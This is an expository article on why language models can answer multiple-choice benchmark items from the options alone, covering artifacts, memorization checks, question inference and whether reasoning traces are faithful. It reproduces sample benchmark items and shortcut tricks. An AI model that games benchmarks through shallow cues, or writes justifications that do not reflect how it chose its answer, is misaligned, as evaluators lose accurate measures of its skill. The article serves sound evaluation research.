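# How language models answer multiple-choice questions without seeing the question

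## The choices-only test, its first results and the check for memorization

Researchers use multiple-choice benchmarks to score language models. Each benchmark is a set of questions with listed options, one of which is marked correct. The model reads a question and its options and outputs a letter, and its accuracy is the share of letters that match the answer key. The format is popular because scoring is easy and because people take the same kind of exam. But language models can often pick the correct option when they see only the options. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) documented this on three widely used benchmarks and tested several explanations.

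In their slides presenting the work, Balepur and colleagues use an algebra question as an example. The task is to find the zeros of a polynomial (the numbers at which it equals 0) in arithmetic modulo 7, where only the remainder after division by 7 counts.

| | Full prompt | Choices-only prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which numbers are zeros of x³ + 2x + 2, modulo 7? | (left out) |
| Options | (A) 1 (B) 2 (C) 2, 3 (D) 6 | (A) 1 (B) 2 (C) 2, 3 (D) 6 |

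Someone who sees the question can solve it by routine substitution. Substituting 2 gives 14 and substituting 3 gives 35, both multiples of 7, and no other number from 0 to 6 works, so C is correct. Someone who sees only the options and knows no algebra might still pick C because it is the only option with two numbers in it.

One such success could be luck. Over thousands of items, though, guessing gets about one in four right, so a model that does clearly better when shown only the options must be getting information from somewhere other than the question. Its score on the full items then reflects both the skill they are meant to test and whatever else leads it to the right answer. This matters because people use these scores to rank models. The Open LLM Leaderboard and the Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, two prominent comparisons when the 2024 paper came out, both relied on multiple-choice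 items.

### Baselines that leave part of the input out

A choices-only score is usually compared with the majority baseline, the score from always giving the letter that is most often correct in the dataset. This is a better comparison than 25% because answer keys are rarely perfectly balanced, and a model that merely favors one letter will beat 25% if that letter is correct often enough. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), a paper on legal benchmarks, warns about this problem. Sampling noise aside, a preference for certain letters cannot beat the majority baseline. Suppose a model picks each letter with some fixed probability p, whatever the options contain, and that letter is correct for a share f of the items. The model's expected accuracy is the sum of p × f over the four letters. This is a weighted average of the f values, so it cannot exceed the largest of them, which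 is the majority baseline.

A partial-input baseline is a model that gets only part of each item, to test whether the missing part is necessary. The method became established in 2018 in natural language inference, where a system decides whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise, contradicts it or does neither. Because the label describes how the two sentences relate, either one alone should be of little use for predicting it. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) reports results on ten datasets for a neural classifier trained on the hypotheses alone. The classifier beat the majority baseline on six of them, including the Stanford dataset SNLI, where it reached 69.0% against the baseline's 34.3%.

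The choices-only test had a precedent in work on the Story Cloze task, in which a system chooses between two endings for a four-sentence story. Schwartz and colleagues achieved the best results of 2017 with a linear classifier that used the writing style of the endings and ignored the story.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, got 67% on SNLI with a classifier that sees little more than which words and word pairs occur in the hypothesis. They then looked for the words that gave the answers away. These clues came from the habits of the paid online workers who had written the hypotheses, three per premise. To contradict a premise, workers often used "nobody", "no" or "never", or mentioned a cat when the photo showed a dog. To write something that might be true, they often added a purpose or a cause, which made those sentences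 longer. Patterns that give away correct answers because of how a dataset was made are called artifacts. They also inflated the scores of systems that saw both the premise and the hypothesis. The strongest of three such systems got 86.5% on SNLI as a whole but 72.7% on the items that the hypothesis-only classifier got wrong.

Poliak and colleagues also distinguished between judging a hypothesis from knowledge of the world and relying on statistical quirks of one dataset. Only the first is defensible, even if it is not quite the task. The distinction recurs in the later debate about multiple-choice tests.

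### From a trained classifier to a prompt

All these baselines needed training on many labeled examples from the dataset under test. Balepur and colleagues replaced that training with a few-shot prompt, which gives the model several solved examples and then the new item, without changing its weights. In the choices-only version, the solved examples also omit their questions and show only the four options and the correct letter. A model has little chance to learn a dataset's quirks from a few such examples, so whatever it uses to answer must come largely from pretraining.

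The paper describes itself as the first to show high choices-only accuracy of language models in a few-shot setting. That is correct as worded, but an earlier paper had already found high choices-only accuracy without solved examples. *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Li, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021) tested DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher with an "answer-only baseline". This method computed the average log-probability per token that the model gave to each option's text, with no question before it, and chose the option with the highest value. It scored 57.0% on HellaSwag, a benchmark of short passages with four possible endings, where random choice gives 25%. On PIQA, which has two options per item, it scored 73.2%. On two other commonsense benchmarks, WinoGrande and Social IQa, it stayed close to chance. Gopher had no training on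 these tasks. The main difference from the 2024 prompt is that the earlier method scored each option separately, while the 2024 prompt lists all four options together and requires the model to name a letter.

The 2024 experiments used four open models, all released in 2023 and all long since overtaken: LLaMA-2 70B from Meta, Falcon 40B, Mixtral 8x7B and the small Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters. The benchmarks were these:

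| Benchmark | Content | Items | Solved examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (Challenge set) | grade-school science | 1,165 | 25 (20 for Falcon) |
| MMLU | 57 academic and professional subjects | 14,032 | 5 per subject |
| HellaSwag | choosing the ending of a passage | 10,042 | 10 |

Models sometimes output something other than one of the four letters. Balepur and colleagues scored each of these invalid outputs as 0.25, the expected score of a random guess, because they thought the unusual prompt was probably at fault rather than the model. This rule barely affects the choices-only results, since at least 98.9% of outputs to the choices-only prompts were valid for every model and dataset. The paper's conclusions also hold when invalid outputs count as wrong.

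In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the choices-only prompt beat the majority baseline at a strict significance threshold (p < 0.00005). The largest gain was 0.33, for LLaMA-2 70B on HellaSwag, where the model picked the right ending 58.5% of the time without the passage. HellaSwag is a special case because people wrote its correct endings and a language model wrote its distractors, the options marked as wrong. But the effect persists in newer models. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) reports that all twelve of the models it tested scored well above chance from the choices alone.

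Choices-only accuracy also rose with size when Balepur and colleagues compared the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2. Li, Kuncoro and colleagues found the same trend in the Gopher family, where accuracy on HellaSwag without the passage rose from 25.8% at 44 million parameters to 43.2% at 1.4 billion and 57.0% at 280 billion. Accuracy with the passage rose faster, from 28.0% to 79.1%, so the larger models did not improve only by exploiting the endings. Both groups suspect that larger models make more use of artifacts, but other explanations fit the trend just as well, including better general knowledge and better memory for training text.

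All the 2024 numbers come from single runs. This is a small concern for the headline result of 58.5%, because with 10,042 items the sampling error is about half a percentage point. The prompts are a larger concern, because the authors used the first ones they tried and expect that tuning would raise choices-only accuracy. They left out closed models such as ChatGPT because of the cost of running each dataset 16 times for the full set of experiments.

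### The check for memorization

One possible explanation is that the models had seen the test during training, since developers train models on public web pages and benchmarks appear on such pages. Li, Guerin and Lin (2023), in *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models*, searched for benchmark items on pages indexed by Common Crawl, a large public web archive. They found the question together with its correct answer for 24.1% of ARC items, 24.3% of MMLU items and 12.0% of HellaSwag items. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on the LLaMA-2 models, compares HellaSwag items by how much of their text occurs in the training data. The 70B model, which also did best on HellaSwag without the passage, scored 92.2% on items with at least four fifths of their tokens in the training data and 80.0% on items with less than one fifth.

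Balepur and colleagues designed three prompts to isolate the effect of memory. Each keeps the question and still requires a letter, but removes everything that could tell one letter from another:

- The gold-choices prompt prints the text of the correct option four times, after A, B, C and D.
- The empty-choices prompt prints the four letters with nothing after them.
- The no-choices prompt goes straight from the question to the place for the answer.

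In the earlier algebra item, a model that can find the zeros knows that the answer is "2, 3", but every option reads "2, 3" under the gold-choices prompt, and no option has any text under the other two. Neither algebra skill nor cues in the wording of the options can therefore help the model choose a letter. The bound on letter habits still applies, so the model can score reliably above the majority baseline only if it has memorized that the answer to this question was C.

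Across the 36 combinations of three prompts, four models and three datasets, just one score passed the majority baseline, and only by a little. A rerun of LLaMA-2 with greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable next token, gave very similar results. Falcon's results are the weakest evidence, because without option text it gave invalid outputs on about a quarter of the HellaSwag items, and the 0.25 rule pulls such scores toward chance. Nearly all of LLaMA-2's outputs were valid, so the rule had little effect on its scores. These models had not memorized the answer key, at least not in a form that the question could trigger.

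The authors concede one gap in the check for memorization. If a developer had trained a model on the test set with the options shuffled, there would be no fixed letter for the model to remember, and the prompts would not detect this training. The authors assume that nobody had done this, which seems fair for these four models.

A second gap is more serious and doesn't depend on bad intent. The memorization prompts show the question but hide the options, or at least the differences between them, so they test only for memory that the question triggers. The result to be explained comes from choices-only prompts, where only the option text could trigger memory. Suppose a model was trained on a web page that states a question and its answer in plain prose. It has no answer letter to recall and fails all three memorization prompts. Given the four options, it may still assign a higher probability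 to the one whose wording appeared in its training data.

Much of the known leakage could work this way. Li, Guerin and Lin searched for the question with its correct answer filled in, ignoring letters and distractors. HellaSwag is even more exposed. *Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a family of English-French models, points out that part of the benchmark's text comes from the how-to site WikiHow. For those items, the correct ending was on a public page before the benchmark existed, whereas a text generator produced the distractors. A model could therefore recognize the correct ending without having seen HellaSwag.

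There is direct evidence that models can store option text. Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models*, removed one wrong option from MMLU items, showed models the question and the remaining options, and had them fill the gap. Knowledge of the subject is little help in reproducing a wrong option, because many wrong options are possible. ChatGPT reproduced the missing option exactly in 52% of cases and GPT-4 in 57%. When Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, repeated the test with six newer models on 513 MMLU questions, exact matches ranged from 0% to 21.4%. Their headline figure, signs of memorization in 72.5% of cases, also counts options that match only half the words and single words filled into the question, both of which a model could often guess from knowledge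 of the subject. These tests included none of the four models from 2024, so they show that such memory exists but not that it produced the choices-only scores.

Other results suggest that memorization explains at most part of the choices-only accuracy on HellaSwag. Gopher's developers had removed documents that overlapped heavily with the evaluation sets from its training data, yet Gopher still scored 57.0% from the endings alone, close to LLaMA-2's 58.5%. Balepur and colleagues also trained a choices-only classifier of the older kind on HellaSwag's training items, using the much smaller T5-Large. It scored 72.1% on the evaluation items, well above LLaMA-2, so the endings must contain cues that also work on items a model wasn't trained on.

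The source of LLaMA-2's success on ARC is harder to establish. The T5 classifier stayed near the majority baseline there, which suggests that the success came from pretraining and not from patterns peculiar to the dataset. But ARC's training set is far smaller than HellaSwag's, so T5 may have had too little to learn from. Pretraining can supply general knowledge or memorized items, and the evidence on memorization conflicts. Li, Guerin and Lin found LLaMA-2 70B about 11 points better on ARC items they had located online. Meta, which could search the training data itself, saw a boost only on HellaSwag and MMLU among its evaluation datasets. Comparing choices-only accuracy on items that occur in the training data with accuracy on those that do not would show how memorization affects accuracy, though Balepur and colleagues set contamination analysis aside on the grounds that it does not reveal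 this. They also lacked access to the models' internals, so they could not check whether a model gave unusually high probability to particular options, which might indicate that it had seen the text before.

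## Cues in the answer options

Even without memorized text, a model can use an item's options in two ways. It may favor or reject an option based on that option alone, or it may compare the options with one another. Balepur and colleagues call these individual priors and group dynamics. Their example of an individual prior is a model that favors "Albert Einstein" whatever the question is. Group dynamics are involved when three options are odd numbers and the fourth is even, because the even one stands out only beside the others. The "2, 3" in the earlier algebra item stands out for the same reason. In an example from *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks, a soda can is listed with Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine, and is the only option that involves a beverage. A model could also use group dynamics in a more elaborate way, by guessing from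 that list that the missing question was about recycling.

### Showing the options one at a time

To isolate individual priors, Balepur and colleagues showed a model a single option with no question and had it answer True or False. Four such labels per item are not directly comparable with one choice among four letters, so they converted the labels into a score:

- If the model labels no option True, it has no preference and scores 0.25, as for a guess.
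- If it labels some options True but not the correct one, it scores 0.
- If the correct option is one of k options it labels True, it scores 1/k, the chance of picking the right one among them.

For the algebra item, where "2, 3" is correct, the scores would look like this:

| Options the model labels True | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0.25 |
| "1" and "6" | 0 |
| "2" and "2, 3" | 0.5 |
| "2, 3" only | 1 |

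Labeling more options True does not by itself change a model's expected score after the conversion. If a model labels k of the four options True at random, the correct option is among them with probability k/4, and the model then scores 1/k, so its expected score is 0.25 for any k.

On ARC and MMLU, LLaMA-2, Mixtral and Phi-2 all did better when they saw the four options together than when they saw them one at a time. The authors conclude that individual priors don't fully explain choices-only accuracy and that the models probably compare options. On HellaSwag, LLaMA-2 again did better with all four endings together, and even outperformed its own results when it saw the passage with one ending at a time. Mixtral and Phi-2 did better with single endings. The authors suggest that these two relied mainly on individual priors and had trouble with the long prompts needed to show four endings.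 They left Falcon out of the comparison because it scored close to the majority baseline on ARC and HellaSwag when it saw one option at a time.

The True/False labels discard degrees of confidence, which weakens the case for group dynamics. Suppose a model gives the correct option a 45% chance of being right and each of the others 20%. It labels all four False and scores 0.25, even though it rates the correct option highest. If it gives the correct option 90% and one distractor 60%, it labels both True and scores 0.5. In both cases, comparing the four estimates would have identified the answer without showing the model the options together, so the score may understate individual priors.

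The solved examples in the prompt may have the same effect. About half of them show a correct option labeled True, but only one option in four is correct, so the examples may lead a model to label too many options True. A model that always labels two options True can't average more than 0.5. Each solved example also contains one option instead of four, so the model has a quarter as much text from which to learn a benchmark's style.

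Random sampling of outputs also lowered accuracy somewhat. With greedy decoding, LLaMA-2 scored higher from single options on all three benchmarks, but still lower than with all four options shown together. A better test would rank the options by the probability the model assigns to "True".

A newer comparison on HellaSwag does keep degrees of confidence. Without showing the passage, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, scored each ending separately by average log-probability, as in the Gopher experiment, and also showed two of their models all four endings at once. Qwen 2.5 32B picked the right ending 62% of the time with the first method and 70% with the second, while OLMo 2 32B fell from 65% to 50%. Log-probability measures how likely a text is, which differs from a judgment that it is correct. But these results show that single endings contain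 enough information for more than 60% accuracy, and that the effect of showing them together varies by model, as it did in 2024.

### Human endings and machine-written distractors

Single endings are so informative on HellaSwag because only the distractors are machine-written. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues generated them with OpenAI's first GPT model (*HellaSwag*, 2019). They knew from an earlier benchmark, SWAG, that the endings alone could reveal the answer. After training on SWAG, the language model BERT scored 86.7% with the context and 74.8% from the endings alone. It still scored 60.4% when they also scrambled the words within each ending.

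HellaSwag used adversarial filtering to reduce cues in the answer options. The method repeatedly trained BERT-Large to distinguish real endings from generated ones and replaced the generated endings that it identified easily. For the two-sentence WikiHow endings, BERT-Large's accuracy leveled off at about 40%, compared with 25% for chance. After training on the finished benchmark, it answered 46.7% of the validation items correctly when given the context.

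This procedure removes only the cues that the filtering model can detect. The T5-Large classifier still scored 72.1% using cues in the endings. Balepur and colleagues point out that T5 had much less pretraining than the four large models, so these cues probably reflect regularities of the benchmark rather than knowledge about the world.

Some of these cues are easy to see. Chizhov and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash annotate all 10,042 validation items, and it found implausible wording among the distractors of 85.1% of them. One distractor recommends "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats" for a car. Gemini also found grammar mistakes or typos in the distractors of 68.6% of items and in the correct ending of 24.1%. Part of this gap arises because each item has three distractors, any of which could contain the mistake. If mistakes occurred independently, about 32% of individual distractors would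 have one, so grammar alone is a modest cue. Implausible wording is probably a stronger one. Length is also a cue, because generated endings are often shorter than real ones and longer texts tend to get a higher average log-probability per token.

### The odd one out on TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, had cues in its answer options. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) described two tricks for guessing the correct answer without seeing the question. Alex Turner, who writes online as TurnTrout, did the work with Mark Kurzeja during a Google DeepMind project.

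The first trick is to eliminate any option that would make another option true as well, because only one option can be correct. Among the answers about the meaning of the song "Puff the Magic Dragon", smoking weed and smoking marijuana mean the same thing, so neither can be the only correct answer. Likewise, if Jesus turned water into wine, then water can be turned into wine, so the more specific of these two options can be eliminated. Elimination alone is enough to answer at least a quarter of the questions. The second trick is to pick the odd one out. For a question about staring at your reflection in a lake, five options have you falling in, drowning, dying or falling in love with yourself, while the sixth, which is correct, is that nothing happens. Always choosing the odd one out gives 73% accuracy, compared with 22.4% for random guessing.

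A simple decision tree combines the tricks. It finds which options each trick leaves, keeps the smaller set and guesses within it. Its expected accuracy is 79.6%, but that figure depends on a person's labels for 256 questions, and TurnTrout later noted a logical error that probably makes it slightly too high. Better evidence comes from a version that was actually run, in which Gemini 1.5 Pro judged which options implied others and which stood out, without seeing the question. That version scored 66.6%, compared with 60% for GPT-4 at its release, when it was shown the question.

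Both tricks require a model to see the options together. TruthfulQA originally scored each option separately by its log-probability, so the models it tested could not compare options. It included many reference answers that paraphrased one another, to help grade free-form responses. The weakness appeared when other researchers began listing all the options in one prompt.

The creators responded with a version that pairs one correct answer with one incorrect answer, similar in length and format where possible. With only two options, there is no odd one out. The creators also found that nearly all models scored higher on this version than on the original, and took this as a sign that models had not been exploiting the extra options. This is weak evidence, because guessing gives 50% on the new version and less than 25% on the old one. A model could have benefited from exploiting the extra options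 and still scored lower when there were five or six.

The new version still has individual cues. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on six properties of an answer's text, including its length and how many negations and hedging words it contains. Judging each answer by itself, the classifier correctly labeled 68.9% of the 1,580 answers as true or false. Without the negation count, accuracy fell to 62.5%. The authors warn that this cue is not purely stylistic, because the right reply to a question about a misconception is often a denial. Cues can be much cruder when a model writes only the wrong answers. In HaluEval QA, which tests whether models recognize invented answers, the authors found that the invented answers average 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3.

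### Training a classifier on the options alone

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) advocate grading free-form answers instead of using multiple choice. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, to pick the correct option from the options alone, without telling it which cues to use. They trained on a benchmark's training items where it had some, and otherwise trained on half of the test items and evaluated on the other half.

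Raw accuracies are hard to compare between benchmarks with different numbers of options, so the last column gives an estimate of the share of items that the classifier solved, assuming it guessed the rest. This share is (a − c)/(1 − c), where a is the accuracy and c is the chance level.

| Benchmark | Options | Chance | Accuracy without the question | Estimated share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
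| MMLU | 4 | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA, two-option version | 2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| HellaSwag | 4 | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 4 | 25% | 93% | 91% |

GPT-4 Turbo wrote additional distractors for MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. The extra options lower the accuracy of random guessing, but the classifier still did better on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU. Chandak and colleagues give examples of cues it could exploit. In a biology item, the correct option is a list much longer than the other nine options. In a chemistry item about a change in entropy, nine options end in the unit J/K and the correct one is 0 with no unit. They suspect that model-written options make such shortcuts more common. Consistent with this, their classifier reached 61% on a replication of MMLU in which a language model had written the questions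 and all the options.

GoldenSwag is the most surprising case because Chizhov and colleagues made it by cleaning HellaSwag. They removed items with faulty text, items with large differences in length, and items that at least seven of ten models had answered without the passage, which left 1,525. Smaller models then scored below chance from the endings alone, possibly because the likelier-sounding ending was usually wrong. A classifier with access to labels can learn to avoid such endings, which may partly explain why the trained classifier did even better on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag.

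A high score proves that the options contain usable cues, whereas a low score may only mean that this classifier missed them. For two options the argument is short. Let P be the distribution of option pairs with the correct answer first and Q the distribution with it second, and suppose both orders are equally common. A classifier answers "first" on some set A of pairs, and its accuracy is

½P(A) + ½(1 − Q(A)) = ½ + ½(P(A) − Q(A)).

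The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest value of P(A) − Q(A) over all sets A. It ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how separable P and Q are. Each classifier corresponds to only one set, so its accuracy gives a lower bound on the distance. An accuracy of 83% on the two-option TruthfulQA means the distance is at least 0.66, ignoring sampling error, and a better classifier might raise that bound.

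Classifiers can differ widely in the cues they find. Chandak and colleagues also trained DeBERTa, an older and smaller model. It came close to Qwen3-4B on MMLU, HellaSwag and the new TruthfulQA but did not beat the constant-choice baseline on MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA. Testing only DeBERTa might have suggested that those two benchmarks had no cues. ARC may likewise contain cues even though T5 stayed near the majority baseline. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) add in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* that some exploitable patterns are visible only in the full input. For example, if correct options tended to repeat a word from the question, no choices-only classifier could detect the pattern.

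Training also explains why Qwen3-4B scored 41% on MMLU-Pro as a classifier but 23% when Chandak and colleagues only prompted it with the options. Fine-tuning used many labeled items from the benchmark, so the model could learn which of the question writers' habits go with correct answers. The prompted model could use only what it had learned in earlier training. The fine-tuned score therefore mainly measures the benchmark, while the prompted score measures how much a particular model extracts from the options without fine-tuning.

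However, prompted models can use knowledge that surface statistics lack. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* tests this on 11,990 items from Ukrainian judicial exams. Simple rules based on length or position got at most 30.1% right, while Claude Haiku 4.5 got 38.3% from the options alone. One item asks what a child under 14 may do independently, and two of its options are "perform minor everyday transactions" and "perform various everyday transactions". Someone who knows the civil code can recognize the first as real law without reading the question.

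## Inferring the missing question

The most elaborate way a model can use the options is to guess which question they belong to and then answer it. Balepur and colleagues call this abductive question inference, because abduction means reasoning from an observation, here the options, to the explanation that fits it best, here the question. If models do this, answering correctly from the options alone need not be a shortcut, since the model still needs knowledge of the subject to answer the question it has guessed.

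### Having a model write the question

In 2024, Balepur and colleagues split the inference into two prompts. In the first, the model sees the four options and writes a question for them. The second is an ordinary full prompt with the model's question in place of the original. Combining the two steps into one was consistently less accurate.

One ARC question is about how people who need boards might be affected when logging companies cut down trees for lumber mills without planting new ones. Given only the answer options, a model generated a question about what would most likely happen if demand for lumber were high and the supply of trees low. The wording differs, but the two questions were counted as a match because both test the same knowledge.

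A model could ignore the inferred question in the second prompt and answer from the options alone. To test for this, the authors replaced the inferred question with a random one from the test set. The inferred question did better in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, so the models did take the question into account. This doesn't prove that the inferred question helped them, because the random questions might have hurt their performance. The authors raise this possibility in a footnote and respond that the inferred questions were usually answerable from the options.

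A comparison with the plain choices-only prompt avoids that problem. Writing out a question left accuracy about the same on ARC and MMLU, and on HellaSwag it raised accuracy for Falcon, Mixtral and Phi-2. One would expect similar accuracy if models already infer a question silently when they see only the options, but also if they lean toward an option for some other reason and then write a question that suits it.

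The authors also checked whether the two methods succeed on the same items, using Cohen's kappa. If p is the share of items on which both methods are right or both are wrong, and e is the share expected by chance, then kappa is

(p − e)/(1 − e).

The agreement score is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It averaged 0.32 over the 12 combinations. If two methods each got half the items right, a score of 0.32 would mean they agreed on 66% of items, compared with 50% by chance. The paper concludes that models may infer questions implicitly but probably use other strategies too.

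Kappa is limited evidence that the model infers the question, however, because both methods see the same options. Both will tend to succeed where the options contain strong cues, even if neither depends on inferring a question. The baseline for the 0.32 was the agreement between choices-only answers and random answers, which is close to 0. A more useful baseline would be the agreement between two runs of the choices-only prompt, since even those differ because of random sampling.

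### How often the inferred question was the right one

The researchers read LLaMA-2's inferred questions for 50 ARC items that the two-step method got right and 50 that it got wrong.

| | Correct option chosen | Wrong option chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred questions read | 50 | 50 |
| Answerable from the options | 43 | 41 |
| Answerable ones that LLaMA-2 answered correctly | 98% | 90% |
| Answerable ones that matched the original | 42% | 0% |

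When LLaMA-2 failed, it had usually written a question to which one of the distractors was the right answer. It rarely failed by writing an unanswerable question or by getting its own question wrong. When the original item asked which material was least likely to let electricity flow, LLaMA-2 asked for the best conductor and chose copper. Among the successes, Falcon's and Mixtral's questions matched the original in 38% of answerable cases and Phi-2's in 18%. Among the failures, all three models' questions matched in 4–5%.

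Some of the matches were easy. One item asks for a fact about penguins, and all four options begin with "Penguins". Phi-2 generated a question asking for a characteristic of penguins, which counts as a match but adds almost nothing to the options. The authors also did all the coding themselves, and the standard of "same knowledge" leaves room for judgment. They accepted a question about the energy stored in burning wood as a match for one about what happens to a burning log.

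Much of the difference between 42% and 0% is to be expected, because a model that reconstructs the original question and answers it correctly will choose the correct option. A match can appear among the failures only if the model answers the reconstructed question incorrectly, which LLaMA-2 seldom did with its own questions. The absence of matches among the failures is therefore weak evidence of how the model reached its answers.

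The 42% match rate has a different problem, because the model may have chosen an option before it wrote the question. Suppose the options are oil, coal, trees and aluminum, and a model leans toward trees because they are the only living thing. A question about renewable resources is then an obvious one to write, and it may well match the original. One could test for this by marking the correct option, having the model write a question for it and counting the matches. If about 42% matched again, the matches would be no evidence that the model inferred the question before choosing an option.

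A second analysis used 100 of the questions LLaMA-2 inferred on ARC, without sorting them by success. For each question, one annotator with access to Google marked every option that answered it, to separate the quality of the questions from the model's ability to answer them. The score was again 1/k if the correct option was among the k marked, and 0 otherwise. The last column shows each score multiplied by its share.

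| Inferred question | Share of cases | Average score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable | 15% | 0 | 0 |
| Matches the original | 28% | 1 | 0.28 |
| Answerable but different | 57% | 0.293 | 0.17 |
| All | 100% | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The overall score of 0.45 is well above the 0.25 expected from guessing. With 100 cases the standard error is at most 0.05, so the inferred questions clearly contain information about the correct option. Nearly all of the gain over guessing comes from the matching questions, which score 1 almost by definition.

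The paper also argues that the questions that differed from the original tended to be relevant to the correct option, because their mean score of 0.293 is above 0.25. The sample is too small to support this. Scores between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.293 have a standard deviation of at most √(0.293 × 0.707), or about 0.455. Dividing this by √57 gives a standard error of up to 0.06, and a 95% interval of roughly 0.18 to 0.41. Many scores were fractions, so the true error is somewhat smaller, but the difference of 0.043 is still less than one standard error. However, 0.25 may be too high a baseline for this group, since the cases where inference worked best are in the row above.

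The two analyses also give different match rates. In the sorted sample, 18 of the 50 successes and none of the 50 failures had matching questions. If the method is right about half the time on ARC, these counts imply a match rate of about 18% overall, compared with 28% in the second sample. Sampling error could barely explain the gap, and so could a looser standard for what counts as a match.

### Reasoning traces from newer models

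Newer models can write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can examine the reasoning as well as the final letter. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur and colleagues tested twelve models from 2024 and 2025 on 1,000 items each from ARC, MMLU and the graduate-level SuperGPQA. Each model answered with and without reasoning, and with and without the question.

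Reasoning raised choices-only accuracy in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Reasoning helped more often when the question was shown, but the preprint's introduction gives 27 of 36 combinations, while its results section gives 25, counting significant gains. The abstract of the version Balepur and colleagues published in July 2026 gives no count, only "often". It also puts the benefit for choices-only prompts at half the time, which is more than 15 of 36.

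Raising GPT-5 Mini's reasoning effort from low to high made its traces much longer but increased its choices-only accuracy only slightly. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 showed the same pattern. The authors take this as a sign that models use similar strategies however long they reason, so they treat the traces as clues to those strategies rather than as the source of the accuracy.

They coded 180 choices-only traces on ARC, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3 235B, and found five strategies:

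| Strategy | Example |
|---|---|
| Recalling a fact | "Need energy to survive" is true of all living things |
| Eliminating false options | Spiders eat insects, not grass |
| Naming a pattern in the options | Three of the four are non-renewable resources |
| Inferring the question | It is probably about how to get reliable results |
| Using a shallow cue | 1.5 is the "messiest" number |

The authors think only the last of these lets a model avoid the skills that the item is meant to test. Models may normally rely on the other four less than they did in these traces, because the prompt told them that the question was missing and to use "any strategy necessary". With a more standard prompt, Gemini and GPT-5 models declined to answer more often and usually scored a little lower. When the models saw the same items with their questions, they made no guesses about the question in their traces,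 and they usually mentioned shallow cues only after solving the item.

When models inferred a question, it matched the original in 83% of successes and 9% of failures on ARC, and in 77% of successes and 13% of failures on MMLU. The rates for successes are much higher than LLaMA-2's 42%, but they are not directly comparable because LLaMA-2 had to write a question for every item in 2024, whereas these rates cover only traces in which the model chose to infer one.

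Models that inferred the right question usually succeeded, but this contrast between successes and failures is again partly built in, because having the right question is close to having the right answer. In the paper's regression on ARC, trying to infer the question did not predict success (coefficient −0.02, p = 0.91). Using shallow cues predicted failure, roughly halving the odds of success (p = 0.002). The paper reports that traces that don't support their answer also predicted failure, but its table gives p = 0.067, which misses the 5% threshold. On MMLU, no strategy predicted the outcome.

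All of this assumes that a trace reflects how the model reached its answer. The authors ran three checks:

- They compared answers with and without reasoning. The models kept the same answer far more often than chance would predict.
- They had GPT-5 predict each model's chosen option from its trace. It was right more than 90% of the time, though it couldn't tell which traces had led to correct answers.
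- They altered the options of 42 ARC items that the models had answered correctly, for example by duplicating the correct option or inserting a nonsensical one such as "banana". The models always either changed their answer or mentioned the alteration.

A model that guessed an option and then made up a justification would pass the first two checks, because its answer would stay the same and the justification would point to it. The third check is more demanding, but a duplicated option is easy to notice, whereas the cues that matter in real benchmarks can be as subtle as a difference in length. A model also passed if it changed its answer, even when the alteration had made the original answer absurd. The paper calls the traces "soft evidence".

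One of their examples is more convincing because it tests the reason given in the trace. The question asks what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine as the only option not found in a kitchen. When the authors replaced the engine with another correct answer that is found in a kitchen, Gemini chose the glass bottle as the odd one out, which was wrong. Repeating this test on many questions would show how often the reasons in the traces affect the answers.

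Another trace shows how hard it can be to separate question inference from simpler strategies. The options are again oil, coal, trees and aluminum, and the paper presents the trace as a case of inferring the original question. The model first looked for the odd one out and found two candidates, trees as the only renewable resource and aluminum as the only metal. It then came up with a question for each, and chose trees because questions about renewable resources seemed more common in schools. The model therefore singled out the two options before it inferred any question, though it did use its knowledge of what teachers ask to decide between them.

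### Using inferred questions to find shortcuts

*BenchMarker*, the toolkit for finding flawed items, uses question inference to test for shortcuts. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each answer an item from its options alone and then guess the original question. GPT-5 judges whether each guess matches the original. The item counts as having a shortcut only if, by majority vote, the models choose the correct option but infer a different question. In the soda-can example, this criterion is meant to distinguish a model that infers the recycling question from one that picks the only beverage.

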